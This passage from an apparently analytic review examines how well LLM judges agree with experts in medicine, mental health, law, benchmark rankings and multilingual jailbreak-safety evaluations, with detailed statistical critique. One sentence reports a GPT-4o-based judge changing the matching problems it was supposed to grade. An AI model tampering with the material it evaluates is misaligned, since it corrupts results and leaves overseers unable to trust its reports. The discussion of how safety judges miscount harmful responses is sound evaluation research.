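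Even without outcome data, there are ways to check a judge besides measuring its agreement with human ratings. The test by Chen and colleagues also relies on human judgment, but people only have to decide whether one of two nearly identical sentences claims too much. An exam board could do the same with real scripts. Examiners would introduce a single error that should lower the mark by two, or reword a correct answer in clumsier language that should leave the mark unchanged, and then check how the judge's mark changes.

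## Comparisons of judges with experts in medicine, mental health and law

Studies in medicine and law usually validate an LLM judge against qualified experts. The agreement they report depends on the judge, the number of experts, how well the experts agreed with one another, what they could see while rating, and which texts they read.

### Dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of GPT-4, a 2023 model, with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for each field, on topics such as food allergies, diets for managing a disease, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o answer each one. The experts and GPT-4 then chose the better answer overall and on two narrower questions, such as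 which answer was more accurate, and explained each choice. The researchers randomised the order of the answers for both the experts and GPT-4, but they don't report whether the experts knew which model had written which answer.

The judge ran once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. The table shows the judge's agreement with the human experts.

| Question | Dietetics, plain prompt | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health, plain prompt | Mental health, expert persona |
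|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalization | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

The 68% and 64% in the paper's abstract are for the judge with the expert persona. The experts agreed with one another more often, 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. If each model's answer won about half the comparisons, chance agreement would be about 50%. The plain judge's 64% and 60% would then correspond to kappas of only 0.28 and 0.20, and the experts' agreement with one another to 0.50 and 0.44.

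Each field had 25 requests with two narrower questions each, which makes 50 questions, or about ten for each criterion. The fall from 70% to 40% on clarity therefore comes from about three choices, and the persona's four-point gain on overall preference is one request in 25. This is too little data to show which criteria GPT-4 judges best, or whether telling it to act as an expert helps.

Szymanski and colleagues then asked ten people without professional training in each field which answer was better overall. GPT-4 with the plain prompt agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, well above its agreement with the experts. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this may be because developers tune their models on the preferences of ordinary users. The gap could also arise if GPT-4 and the untrained raters both favored longer answers. It is also less certain than the reported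 p-value of below 0.0001 implies. In dietetics, the gap amounts to four of the 25 requests, which could easily be chance. A p-value that small is possible only if the test counts every person's rating separately, although ratings of the same request are not independent.

The written explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected to advice for a person with diabetes, saying it was more important to explain the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. Its explanations mostly repeated points from the request or the answers, while the experts drew on knowledge that appeared in neither. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, whereas one psychologist preferred a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with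 obsessive-compulsive disorder.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about the judges available in late 2026. The explanations are a reason to check whether any newer judge's disagreements with experts are concentrated on harmful answers.

### Empathy in supportive conversations

A later study of a related skill reached a much more favourable conclusion. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 text conversations in which one side describes a personal problem and a person offers support. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own questionnaire. The questionnaires contain 21 questions in total, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or encouraged the other person to say more.

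Three of the paper's authors served as the experts. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They rated every conversation independently of one another, though as authors they knew the study's purpose. The LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 preview), GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). All three performed similarly, and the main results are for Gemini.

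Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini's ratings with the median of three experts' ratings across 21 questions. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60. Agreement between individual experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Gemini's reliability approaches that of a trained expert.

The two medians are not quite comparable. A median of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so a rater will usually match the panel better than they match one colleague. If weighted kappa is treated as a reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula turns 0.58 for one expert into about 0.81 for three. A fourth expert as good as the others could then be expected to match the panel at

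√(0.58 × 0.81) ≈ 0.68

By this rough calculation, Gemini, at 0.60, was somewhat less reliable than a fourth expert would have been. The crowdworkers, members of the public paid to rate texts online, agreed with the experts far less than Gemini did. Their median kappa with the experts was 0.33 in the paper's results table but 0.20 in its discussion.

The table shows the results for 12 of the 21 questions. The column for experts gives the median of the three pairs.

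| What the question asks about | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
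| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Understanding feelings, as a single rating of empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini matched the experts best where they agreed with one another, mostly on behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. Across all 21 questions, the correlation between the experts' agreement with one another and Gemini's agreement with them was 0.67. The equivalent figure for crowdworkers was 0.17. As a rule of thumb, if experts can't agree on a criterion, its wording probably needs work before a developer automates the scoring.

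The rule has exceptions in both directions. On communicating understanding, two experts agreed at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The panel's median rating was usually close to the ratings of the two who agreed, which helps explain how Gemini reached 0.59 on a question where the typical pair of experts reached 0.29.

The lowest of Gemini's 21 results, 0.17, was on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Experts agreed moderately well on this question, so noise in their ratings doesn't fully explain the result. Having few dismissive replies in the sample could have lowered kappa, but it would have affected the experts' agreement too. A team screening a companion chatbot for harmful replies would care about this question more than most of the others, and the median of 0.60 doesn't show how low Gemini's result on it was.

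The 21 results are also less independent than they look. Nine of the questions come from a single questionnaire on perceived empathy, which asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts' ratings on eight of the nine overlapped so heavily that Kumar and colleagues question whether all of them are needed. Seven of Gemini's 15 results at or above the experts' median of 0.58 come from this questionnaire.

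### Whose opinion the experts represent

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one collection, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding in almost half of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained raters give credit for good intentions, while experts look at the words.

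Part of the gap between Gemini and the crowdworkers may come from their instructions. Gemini's prompt contained the research team's account of empathic communication and three expert-scored examples for each collection, while most crowdworkers had much less guidance. Kumar and colleagues argue that training doesn't close the gap, because the crowdworkers for one collection had up to an hour of training and still fell short of the experts. Yet those crowdworkers had an average kappa of 0.53 with the experts, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 for the other three collections, even though only one of them rated each conversation. Their questionnaire also used a simpler three-point scale, so the comparison doesn't show whether training helped.

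A more fundamental difficulty is that the people who asked for support rated it differently from the experts. They had rated the replies they received on six questions, and their ratings agreed more closely with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that support seekers and crowdworkers may both have rated generously because doing so is socially desirable, which would make their scores more alike than their actual judgments.

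Even so, 0.11 is weak evidence that the experts' ratings measure how a reply makes its recipient feel. A judge that matches those ratings may be suitable for assessing whether trainee counsellors follow professional standards. To measure whether users feel heard, developers would need to validate the judge against the users.

Kumar and colleagues also show that the choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. Many studies treat the experts' labels as the truth and report F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. When Kumar and colleagues scored the experts this way, the experts' average F1 was 63.9 on a questionnaire with a three-point scale and 32.0 on one with a seven-point scale. Their weighted kappa was instead lower on the three-point scale (0.46) than on the seven-point scale (0.60). F1 counts a rating of 5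 instead of 6 as completely wrong, and a longer scale offers more chances to be off by one point.

Researchers can avoid this by dividing the scale into low and high ratings, but the result then depends on the threshold they choose. When one expert and the crowdworkers rated whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 score between them ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the threshold. A health service comparing two published judges by their F1 scores could therefore choose the worse one because its developers used a shorter scale or a more favorable threshold.

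### Two reviews of the health literature

Two scoping reviews published within about a month of each other in 2026 came to different conclusions. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 studies and describes a "systemic governance failure". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies and presents the method as promising, with moderate to strong alignment between LLM judges and experts in many settings.

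Li, Akhtar and colleagues examined how thoroughly the 49 studies had validated their judges. Thirteen studies involved no human evaluators. The median number of evaluators was two across all the studies and three among the 36 that had any. Six studies did not state the evaluators' qualifications. Only two studies tested a judge across medical specialties. None tested whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time, or whether the judge could distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones.

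The other review summarized how closely judges matched experts in studies that reported it. Raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78, and 13 studies reported the correlations described earlier. Together, these groups include at most 36 of the 134 studies, and researchers may be more willing to report agreement when it is high.

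Much of the difference in tone therefore comes from what each review counts. The first treats a study that never compared its judge with a person as a failure of validation, while the second leaves it out of the agreement figures. Their findings are compatible. Li, Akhtar and colleagues also found high agreement (0.82 to 0.93) on structured tasks such as checking clinical documentation, and lower agreement (0.47 to 0.71) on complex reasoning. The second review similarly found the strongest results where the task was narrow and the rubric explicit, and weaker results for open-ended counselling.

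It also reports results that are reasons to read its medians cautiously. In one study, an LLM judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. In another, raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of 0.59 because one rating was much more common than the others. LLM judges of clinical summaries did not reliably detect invented facts, and in some cases an older automatic measure of text similarity correlated better with experts' scores than theirs did. In a benchmark on the design of clinical trials, a judge based on GPT-4o changed the matching problems it was supposed to grade.

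Most of this evidence concerns older models. The most common judges in the larger review were GPT-4o, used in 34 studies, and GPT-4o-mini, used in 17. The review found no large experiment that varied the type of judge or the prompt while keeping the clinical task the same. Differences between the figures in different studies could therefore reflect the model, the rubric, the experts or the cases.

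### Agreement that reflects a shared blind spot

Li, Akhtar and colleagues are most concerned about errors that the judge shares with the system it evaluates. GPT models served as judges in 36 of the 49 studies they reviewed, and were the only judges in 27. If one GPT model writes a clinical note and another grades it, the second may miss a mistake and give the note a high grade because both lack the same medical knowledge. The researchers call this the shared ignorance problem and expect it to be worst for rare diseases and for patients who are poorly represented in the training data.

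Comparing a judge with independent experts can reveal this problem, because an expert who recognises the error will mark the note down and the disagreement will show. The review's claim that standard agreement measures can't detect it is therefore too strong. The claim does apply to the 13 studies without human evaluators, and to small comparisons, since a sample of 50 or 100 notes may contain no case of a rare disease.

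Using several judges helps less than one might hope if they share the same blind spots. Suppose each of three judges is wrong in 15% of cases and the majority verdict counts. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² × (1 − p) + p³

which is about 6% when p is 0.15. Li, Akhtar and colleagues give 5.7%, which leaves out the last term. For judges whose errors are correlated at r, they estimate the majority's error rate as

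independent rate + r × (p − independent rate)

With a correlation (r) of 0.6, the error rate is about 11%, so two extra judges remove only about a quarter of the original errors. The 0.6 is an assumption based on a study in which language models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, which is a different measure from correlation. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend using judges from a different model family than the system being evaluated, and panels from several families when the results could affect patients.

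Experts and judges can both miss errors when they don't have the patient's record. The safety of a medical recommendation can depend on the patient's other illnesses, medicines and earlier treatment. A discharge summary may seem complete but contradict the patient's medication list or omit a pending test result. None of the 49 studies tested whether a judge had this information or used it properly. If the experts in a validation study also see only the summary, they may miss the same contradiction, and their agreement with the judge will count in its favour.

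Few studies compare LLM judges with many clinicians. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, involved 262 physicians, and MedHELM, a wider set of medical tests, involved 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. In both, LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. In MedHELM, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of LLM judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians. In HealthBench, F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the model and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

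These levels are better understood as a comparison with one more clinician. Li, Akhtar and colleagues treat them as a limit on performance set by legitimate disagreement between experts, but under the square-root rule for the reliability ceiling, a perfect judge could correlate at about 0.66 with a single clinician whose reliability is 0.43. MedHELM's result suggests that the panel was about as good as another clinician on those tasks and could still improve.

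### Official exam marks

Legal studies have fewer cases and experts, but one has an unusually strong external criterion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The Public Procurement Office, which supports the chamber, initiated the project to find out how much the technology could help the chamber's members.

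The exam begins with 50 multiple-choice questions, worth 100 points in total. Candidates then have 120 minutes to analyse a case in writing, for up to another 100 points. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik 11B sat the exam under the same conditions as human candidates. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had first tuned their systems on 250 questions and five case studies from earlier exams, and considered the results satisfactory. In the real exam the models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part.

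As described earlier, GPT-4o marked every written paper more generously than the examining committee did and barely separated the good ones from the poor ones. The study can show that serious errors occur under realistic conditions, but it covers too few exam papers to give a useful estimate of GPT-4o's average error or its kappa with the committee. Karp and colleagues point out that legal work needs answers that are always correct, whereas validation studies usually measure whether a judge is correct on average. The multiple-choice part has an answer key, so it didn't need a judge. An automatic marker would save the most work on the written part, where GPT-4o failed as a judge.

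A newer judge might mark the papers more accurately. To show this, researchers would need to compare its marks with a committee's, preferably on a larger set of papers written by human candidates. Language models wrote all the existing papers, and a judge may make different errors on lawyers' work.

### When legal experts barely agree

The study of reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, described in the previous section, has the opposite problem. Its experts agreed so little on comprehensiveness that their ratings are a weak standard for any judge. The reliability ceiling gives an idea of how weak. If the agreement of 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one expert, the reliability of the average of three is

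3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

and the ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.48. The judges' correlations with the average human score were between 0.16 and 0.33, or roughly a third to two-thirds of the highest value to expect. They are low, but part of the shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings.

This calculation is rough because Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used in that study, is not identical to the reliability in the formula, and a value so close to zero is hard to estimate precisely. If the true reliability of one expert were 0.03, the ceiling would be 0.29 and the best judge would have exceeded it. If it were 0.20, the ceiling would be 0.65 and the best judge would have reached only half of it. The data are therefore compatible with either a fairly good judge or a poor one.

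The judges' agreement with one another, 0.41, doesn't resolve this, because they may all be favoring longer texts. More experts would raise the ceiling, but with a reliability of 0.09, reaching 0.80 would take about 18 experts per text. Clearer instructions would probably be a better use of effort. For instance, experts could mark whether an argument covers each required legal point instead of giving one rating for comprehensiveness.

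AppellateGen, the benchmark on appeal judgments, reported a more favourable result on a narrower task, with a kappa of 0.452, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on 50 cases. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the judges. Neither study provides enough evidence for a court or an exam board to rely on a judge for individual decisions.

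### From one set of texts to another

Comparing a judge with several independent experts can show that its scores are about as dependable as another expert's, for one rubric and one kind of text. This is useful if an organisation plans to use the same judge and prompt on more texts from the same source.

Kumar and colleagues' results weakly suggest that some of this fit might extend further. Several of their questionnaires cover nearly the same thing in different collections of conversations. The figures below are kappas between Gemini and the experts.

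| Behaviour | Online mental health forum | Written replies to recorded stories | Live text chats about work | Crowdsourced dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about experiences and feelings | 0.76 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Giving advice | – | 0.74 | 0.66 | – |
| Validating the person | – | 0.60 | 0.63 | – |
| Showing understanding | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Similar questions mostly produced similar results, although the figure for showing understanding was much lower on the crowdsourced dialogues. However, the same three experts rated every collection, and Gemini received scored examples from each collection, so the study doesn't show how it would perform on a new one without such examples. People wrote all the supportive messages, but one intended use is monitoring chatbots. A chatbot's replies may be longer and more uniformly warm, so Gemini's agreement with experts on those replies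 would need a separate test.

A judge's agreement with humans can fall sharply when the items or the task change. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators. When the researchers altered the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24, although the judge and the type of task were the same. GPT-4o's results also varied widely between tasks, from a kappa of 0.88 with experts on the quality of medical images to a correlation of 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses. Kappa and correlation are not interchangeable, but the first result would not have been a good guide to the second.

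Measuring transfer requires a different design. Researchers finalise the judge and its scoring rules using one set of texts, then test them on another set not used in development, such as sessions from a different counselling programme. For clinical use, the review also suggests running a judge in "silent mode" on real cases. The judge scores each case as it arrives, but clinicians don't see the scores and treat patients as usual. Researchers can then examine its errors on the hospital's own patients and records before those errors can affect care.

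## The same judge measured across benchmarks, languages and safety tests

Some researchers refit a judge's scores to each new domain, but developers who use an off-the-shelf judge usually don't. The simplest way to test whether a judge transfers is therefore to run it with the same prompt and settings on several sets of labelled cases. Its agreement with the labels nearly always changes between sets. The reason is harder to identify, because agreement can change even when the judge is equally good at every kind of case.

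### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three English-language benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges came from ten providers and ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. In all three benchmarks the judge compares two answers, but the labels mean different things:

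- MT-Bench: 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, including ties.
- JudgeBench: 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is correct.
- RewardBench: 2,981 pairs whose builders fixed the better answer in advance.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its exact match, the share of its verdicts that matched the human label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 judges, scored 84.9% on exact match and 0.51 on kappa. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If guessing were right half the time, an exact match of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.70 rather than 0.51, and if guessing were right a third of the time, it would give 0.77.

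The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Exact match excludes comparisons the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Including ties also sharply lowered GPT-4's agreement with humans in the original MT-Bench study. An "85% agreement" figure on MT-Bench can therefore reflect the exclusion of ties as well as chance agreement.

The gap between the agreement rate and kappa was smaller on the other benchmarks, averaging 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. When guessing is right half the time, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so the gap equals the share of wrong verdicts. GPT-4o, for example, was wrong on 33% of JudgeBench, close to its gap of 36 points.

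### What a leaderboard position is worth

The table gives kappa for eight of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4=) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
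| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (4=) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8=) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

The paper's abstract gives the largest change of rank as 14 places, but in its results Llama 3.3 70B fell 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Llama's MT-Bench rank could mislead a developer who needs a judge to check mathematics answers. Llama ranks 12 places above MiniMax on MT-Bench, but its lead is only 0.035 in kappa and may be noise, because with 2,391 comparisons each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.03 in either direction. Llama would be much worse at the job, since on JudgeBench it picks the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 87% for MiniMax and 50% for guessing.

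The judges' scores on MT-Bench fall in a narrow range, from 0.376 to 0.511, partly because its labels leave little room for a better judge to score higher. In the original study, agreement between people had a kappa of only about 0.45 when ties were included. OpenAI's models improved on JudgeBench from 0.309 (GPT-4o) to 0.487 (GPT-4.1) and 0.606 (GPT-5.4), but all three scored between 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench.

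Judges rank similarly on JudgeBench and RewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.89 calculated from the published kappas, but MT-Bench's correlation with either is about 0.5. A high rank on JudgeBench or RewardBench is therefore useful evidence of a judge's rank on the other, while a high rank on MT-Bench is much weaker evidence about both. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least one benchmark of preferences and one of correctness. That helps with a shortlist, but none of the three benchmarks involves marking a single answer for partial credit, as an exam board would.

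### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

Norman and colleagues also ran 16 of the judges at least three times on the same items, with the answers in both orders. Two judges gave almost identical verdicts every time but strongly favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the answer in one position is from 50%, so 0.192 corresponds to a split of about 69 to 31.

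A newer model from a good family does not necessarily have low bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias of all, 0.002, but Flash, from the same family, had one of the highest, and GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083.

Answer order generally affected verdicts more on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. Swapping the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%, so a check on MT-Bench alone would have missed most of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were more stable on JudgeBench.

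For every judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the answers was surprisingly low, at less than 0.011. Chen and colleagues found that surface features alone predict 67% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge that usually agrees with those voters would probably share any preference they have for length. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one prompt template and one measure of length. They also switched off the built-in reasoning of seven newer models, and the results might differ with it on.

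### Twenty tasks in 2024

Two years earlier, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) had already found large differences between tasks. The paper tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had rated for qualities from grammar to toxicity. Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.84 on a test of instruction following to −0.24, worse than chance, on a set of safety ratings.

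Noise in the human ratings explains only some of this variation. Where items had several ratings, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well one rater agrees with the raters' combined verdict. GPT-4o nearly matched that level on the QAGS dataset (0.72 against 0.74) but fell far short on Topical Chat, a set of conversations (0.05 against 0.58). On English-to-German translations, its correlation with human scores was 0.63 for a 2020 collection and 0.22 for a 2023 one. The 2023 collection has no comparable human figure, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

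The low agreement on safety partly reflects missing ratings. When asked to rate sensitive material, models often gave an explanation or a refusal instead, and the researchers replaced each invalid answer with a random rating, which pushes agreement towards zero. All the models are now old, but the recommendation to validate a judge separately on each task still fits the 2026 results.

### Engineering and cooking questions

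The datasets in JUDGE-BENCH differ in many ways at once. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) make a narrower comparison in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, which examines how models trained on human preferences in one domain perform in another. They used GPT-5-nano to compare the models' answers with reference answers on two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary. The forums share a format and differ mainly in subject and style of reasoning.

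To check the judge, three annotators in each domain assessed 60 items. Across the two domains, the judge agreed with the annotators 62% to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. If each answer won about half the comparisons, 62% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.24 and 80% to a kappa of 0.60.

Karouzos and colleagues reasonably call the two ranges comparable, but the check is too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy. An agreement rate of 70% on 60 items has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 16. In the study's main results, a trained model's win rate often differed by only a few points between engineering and cooking, which is smaller than either margin. If GPT-5-nano favoured model-written answers slightly more in one domain, that alone could produce such a difference.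 It also scored summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, a task the human check did not cover.

### Why the reported share of harmful responses depends on the judge

Safety testers send a model harmful requests and report what share of its responses are harmful. A judge usually labels the responses, so its errors affect the reported rate. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B and the same rubric, which sorted responses into refusing, evading, complying and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 1.0% of the responses as complying, while gpt-oss-20b labelled 24.8% as complying.

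On 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B, Llama never used the "comply" label, whereas Claude Opus 5 used it for 19.9%. Anyone relying on Llama would have reported that Gemma was perfectly safe. Yet Llama agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of these responses. The reference judge labelled 71.6% of them as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refuse" would have agreed with it almost as often.

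Three small judges, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, labeled most of the complying responses "evasive", probably because they classified responses by style instead of content. A developer can catch this without human labels by counting how often a judge uses each category. Without those three judges, the highest compliance rate was still 2.0 times the lowest on the first set and 2.7 times on the second.

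People labeled only a small sample of the responses, so there are too few human labels to establish which judge was right. Weighted to represent each full set, the human labels give compliance rates of 27% and 28%, compared with 17% and 15% for the reference judge on the same items. The human estimates are uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction, but they suggest that even the reference judge counted too few compliant responses.

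### Accuracy on responses already flagged as harmful

Judges can also label too many responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four older, specialised safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and a classifier built on Llama 2, with human labels for 6,642 responses. The responses came from four open models under five types of attack designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

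The judges' accuracy varied with the type of attack, the target model and the kind of harm. On unmodified harmful requests, the classifier built on Llama 2 correctly judged about 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and about 58% of those from Gemma 27B. The effect of an attack type also depended on the target model, so a single correction for each attack would not work.

Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless didn't help either. For one judge, JailJudge, the estimated probability that a harmful response would score higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64% on Llama's responses, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

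These results come from a difficult selection of cases. Another judge screened every response first, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the clear refusals. A judge that was right on all of 900 clear refusals and on 55 of 100 flagged responses would have an overall accuracy of 95.5%. It could look excellent in an ordinary validation and still do little better than guessing on the flagged cases. The low accuracy doesn't describe the judges' overall performance, but it matters because the reported rate of harmful responses depends on those cases.

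The screening judge raised many false alarms. The paper lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but its percentages are the other way round. If the counts are right, as the paper's description of the ratings suggests, people considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful. When the researchers corrected the success rates for false alarms on one target model, the attack that had looked most effective became the least effective. The correction can't account for harmful responses that the judge missed, because nobody labelled those.

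False alarms also add up, because testers often count a request as successful if the judge flags any of the responses to it. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 87% of the time.

Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of harm. The human raters counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the content would work. A judge trained on a different definition could disagree with them without misreading the response.

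### Six African languages

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's agreement with people depends on the language. They collected responses from five models to 50 harmful prompts in each of six African languages, 1,500 in total. Three native speakers of the language labelled each response as refused, jailbroken (it complied with the harmful request) or deflected (it was off target or showed that the model hadn't understood).

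The table shows how often each of three judges matched the majority human label, the share of responses that people labelled as refusals, and the number of responses, out of 250, on which all three speakers chose different labels. Akinode and colleagues left those split cases out of the agreement figures.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Refusals | Three-way splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
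| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 10 |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | 42.8% | 8 |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 36.4% | 14 |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 26.8% | 13 |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 26.8% | 4 |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 36 |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable in languages with fewer resources, and in Amharic, the only one of the six with a non-Latin script. A different explanation fits GPT-4.1's results closely. Suppose it recognised every refusal and was right on 46% of all other responses, whatever the language. Its expected agreement is then

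share of refusals + 0.46 × (1 − share of refusals)

which comes within three points of the measured figure in all six languages. For Swahili it gives 79%, and for Igbo 60%. On this reading, GPT-4.1 did well in Swahili mainly because the tested models refused more often there. Being right on 46% of the rest is also roughly what a coin toss between the two remaining labels would achieve, so GPT-4.1 may have struggled to tell harmful answers from off-target ones in every language.

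The 46% fits the data but was not measured, and the refusal shares seem to include the split cases. The same rule with a higher percentage fits Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5 in most of the languages, but both did clearly worse in Swahili than it predicts. The rule is therefore a plausible alternative to the language explanation but does not refute it.

The study can't show how much agreement between GPT-4.1 and human reviewers drops from English to the African languages, because its human check did not include English. By GPT-4.1's own labels, averaged over all the models tested, refusals fell from 78% in English to 63% in the African languages, deflections rose from 6% to 20%, and jailbroken responses barely changed, at 16% and 17%. A human check in English would probably find higher agreement even if GPT-4.1 judged every language equally well, because refusals are more common in English.

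GPT-4.1 may also have missed many harmful responses. People labelled 47% of GPT-4o's responses in the African languages as jailbroken on a set of 50 prompts, while GPT-4.1 labelled 24% as jailbroken on the full set. People's rates were higher than GPT-4.1's for all five models in the human check, although the 50 prompts may have been more effective than the full set.

### Three causes of a drop

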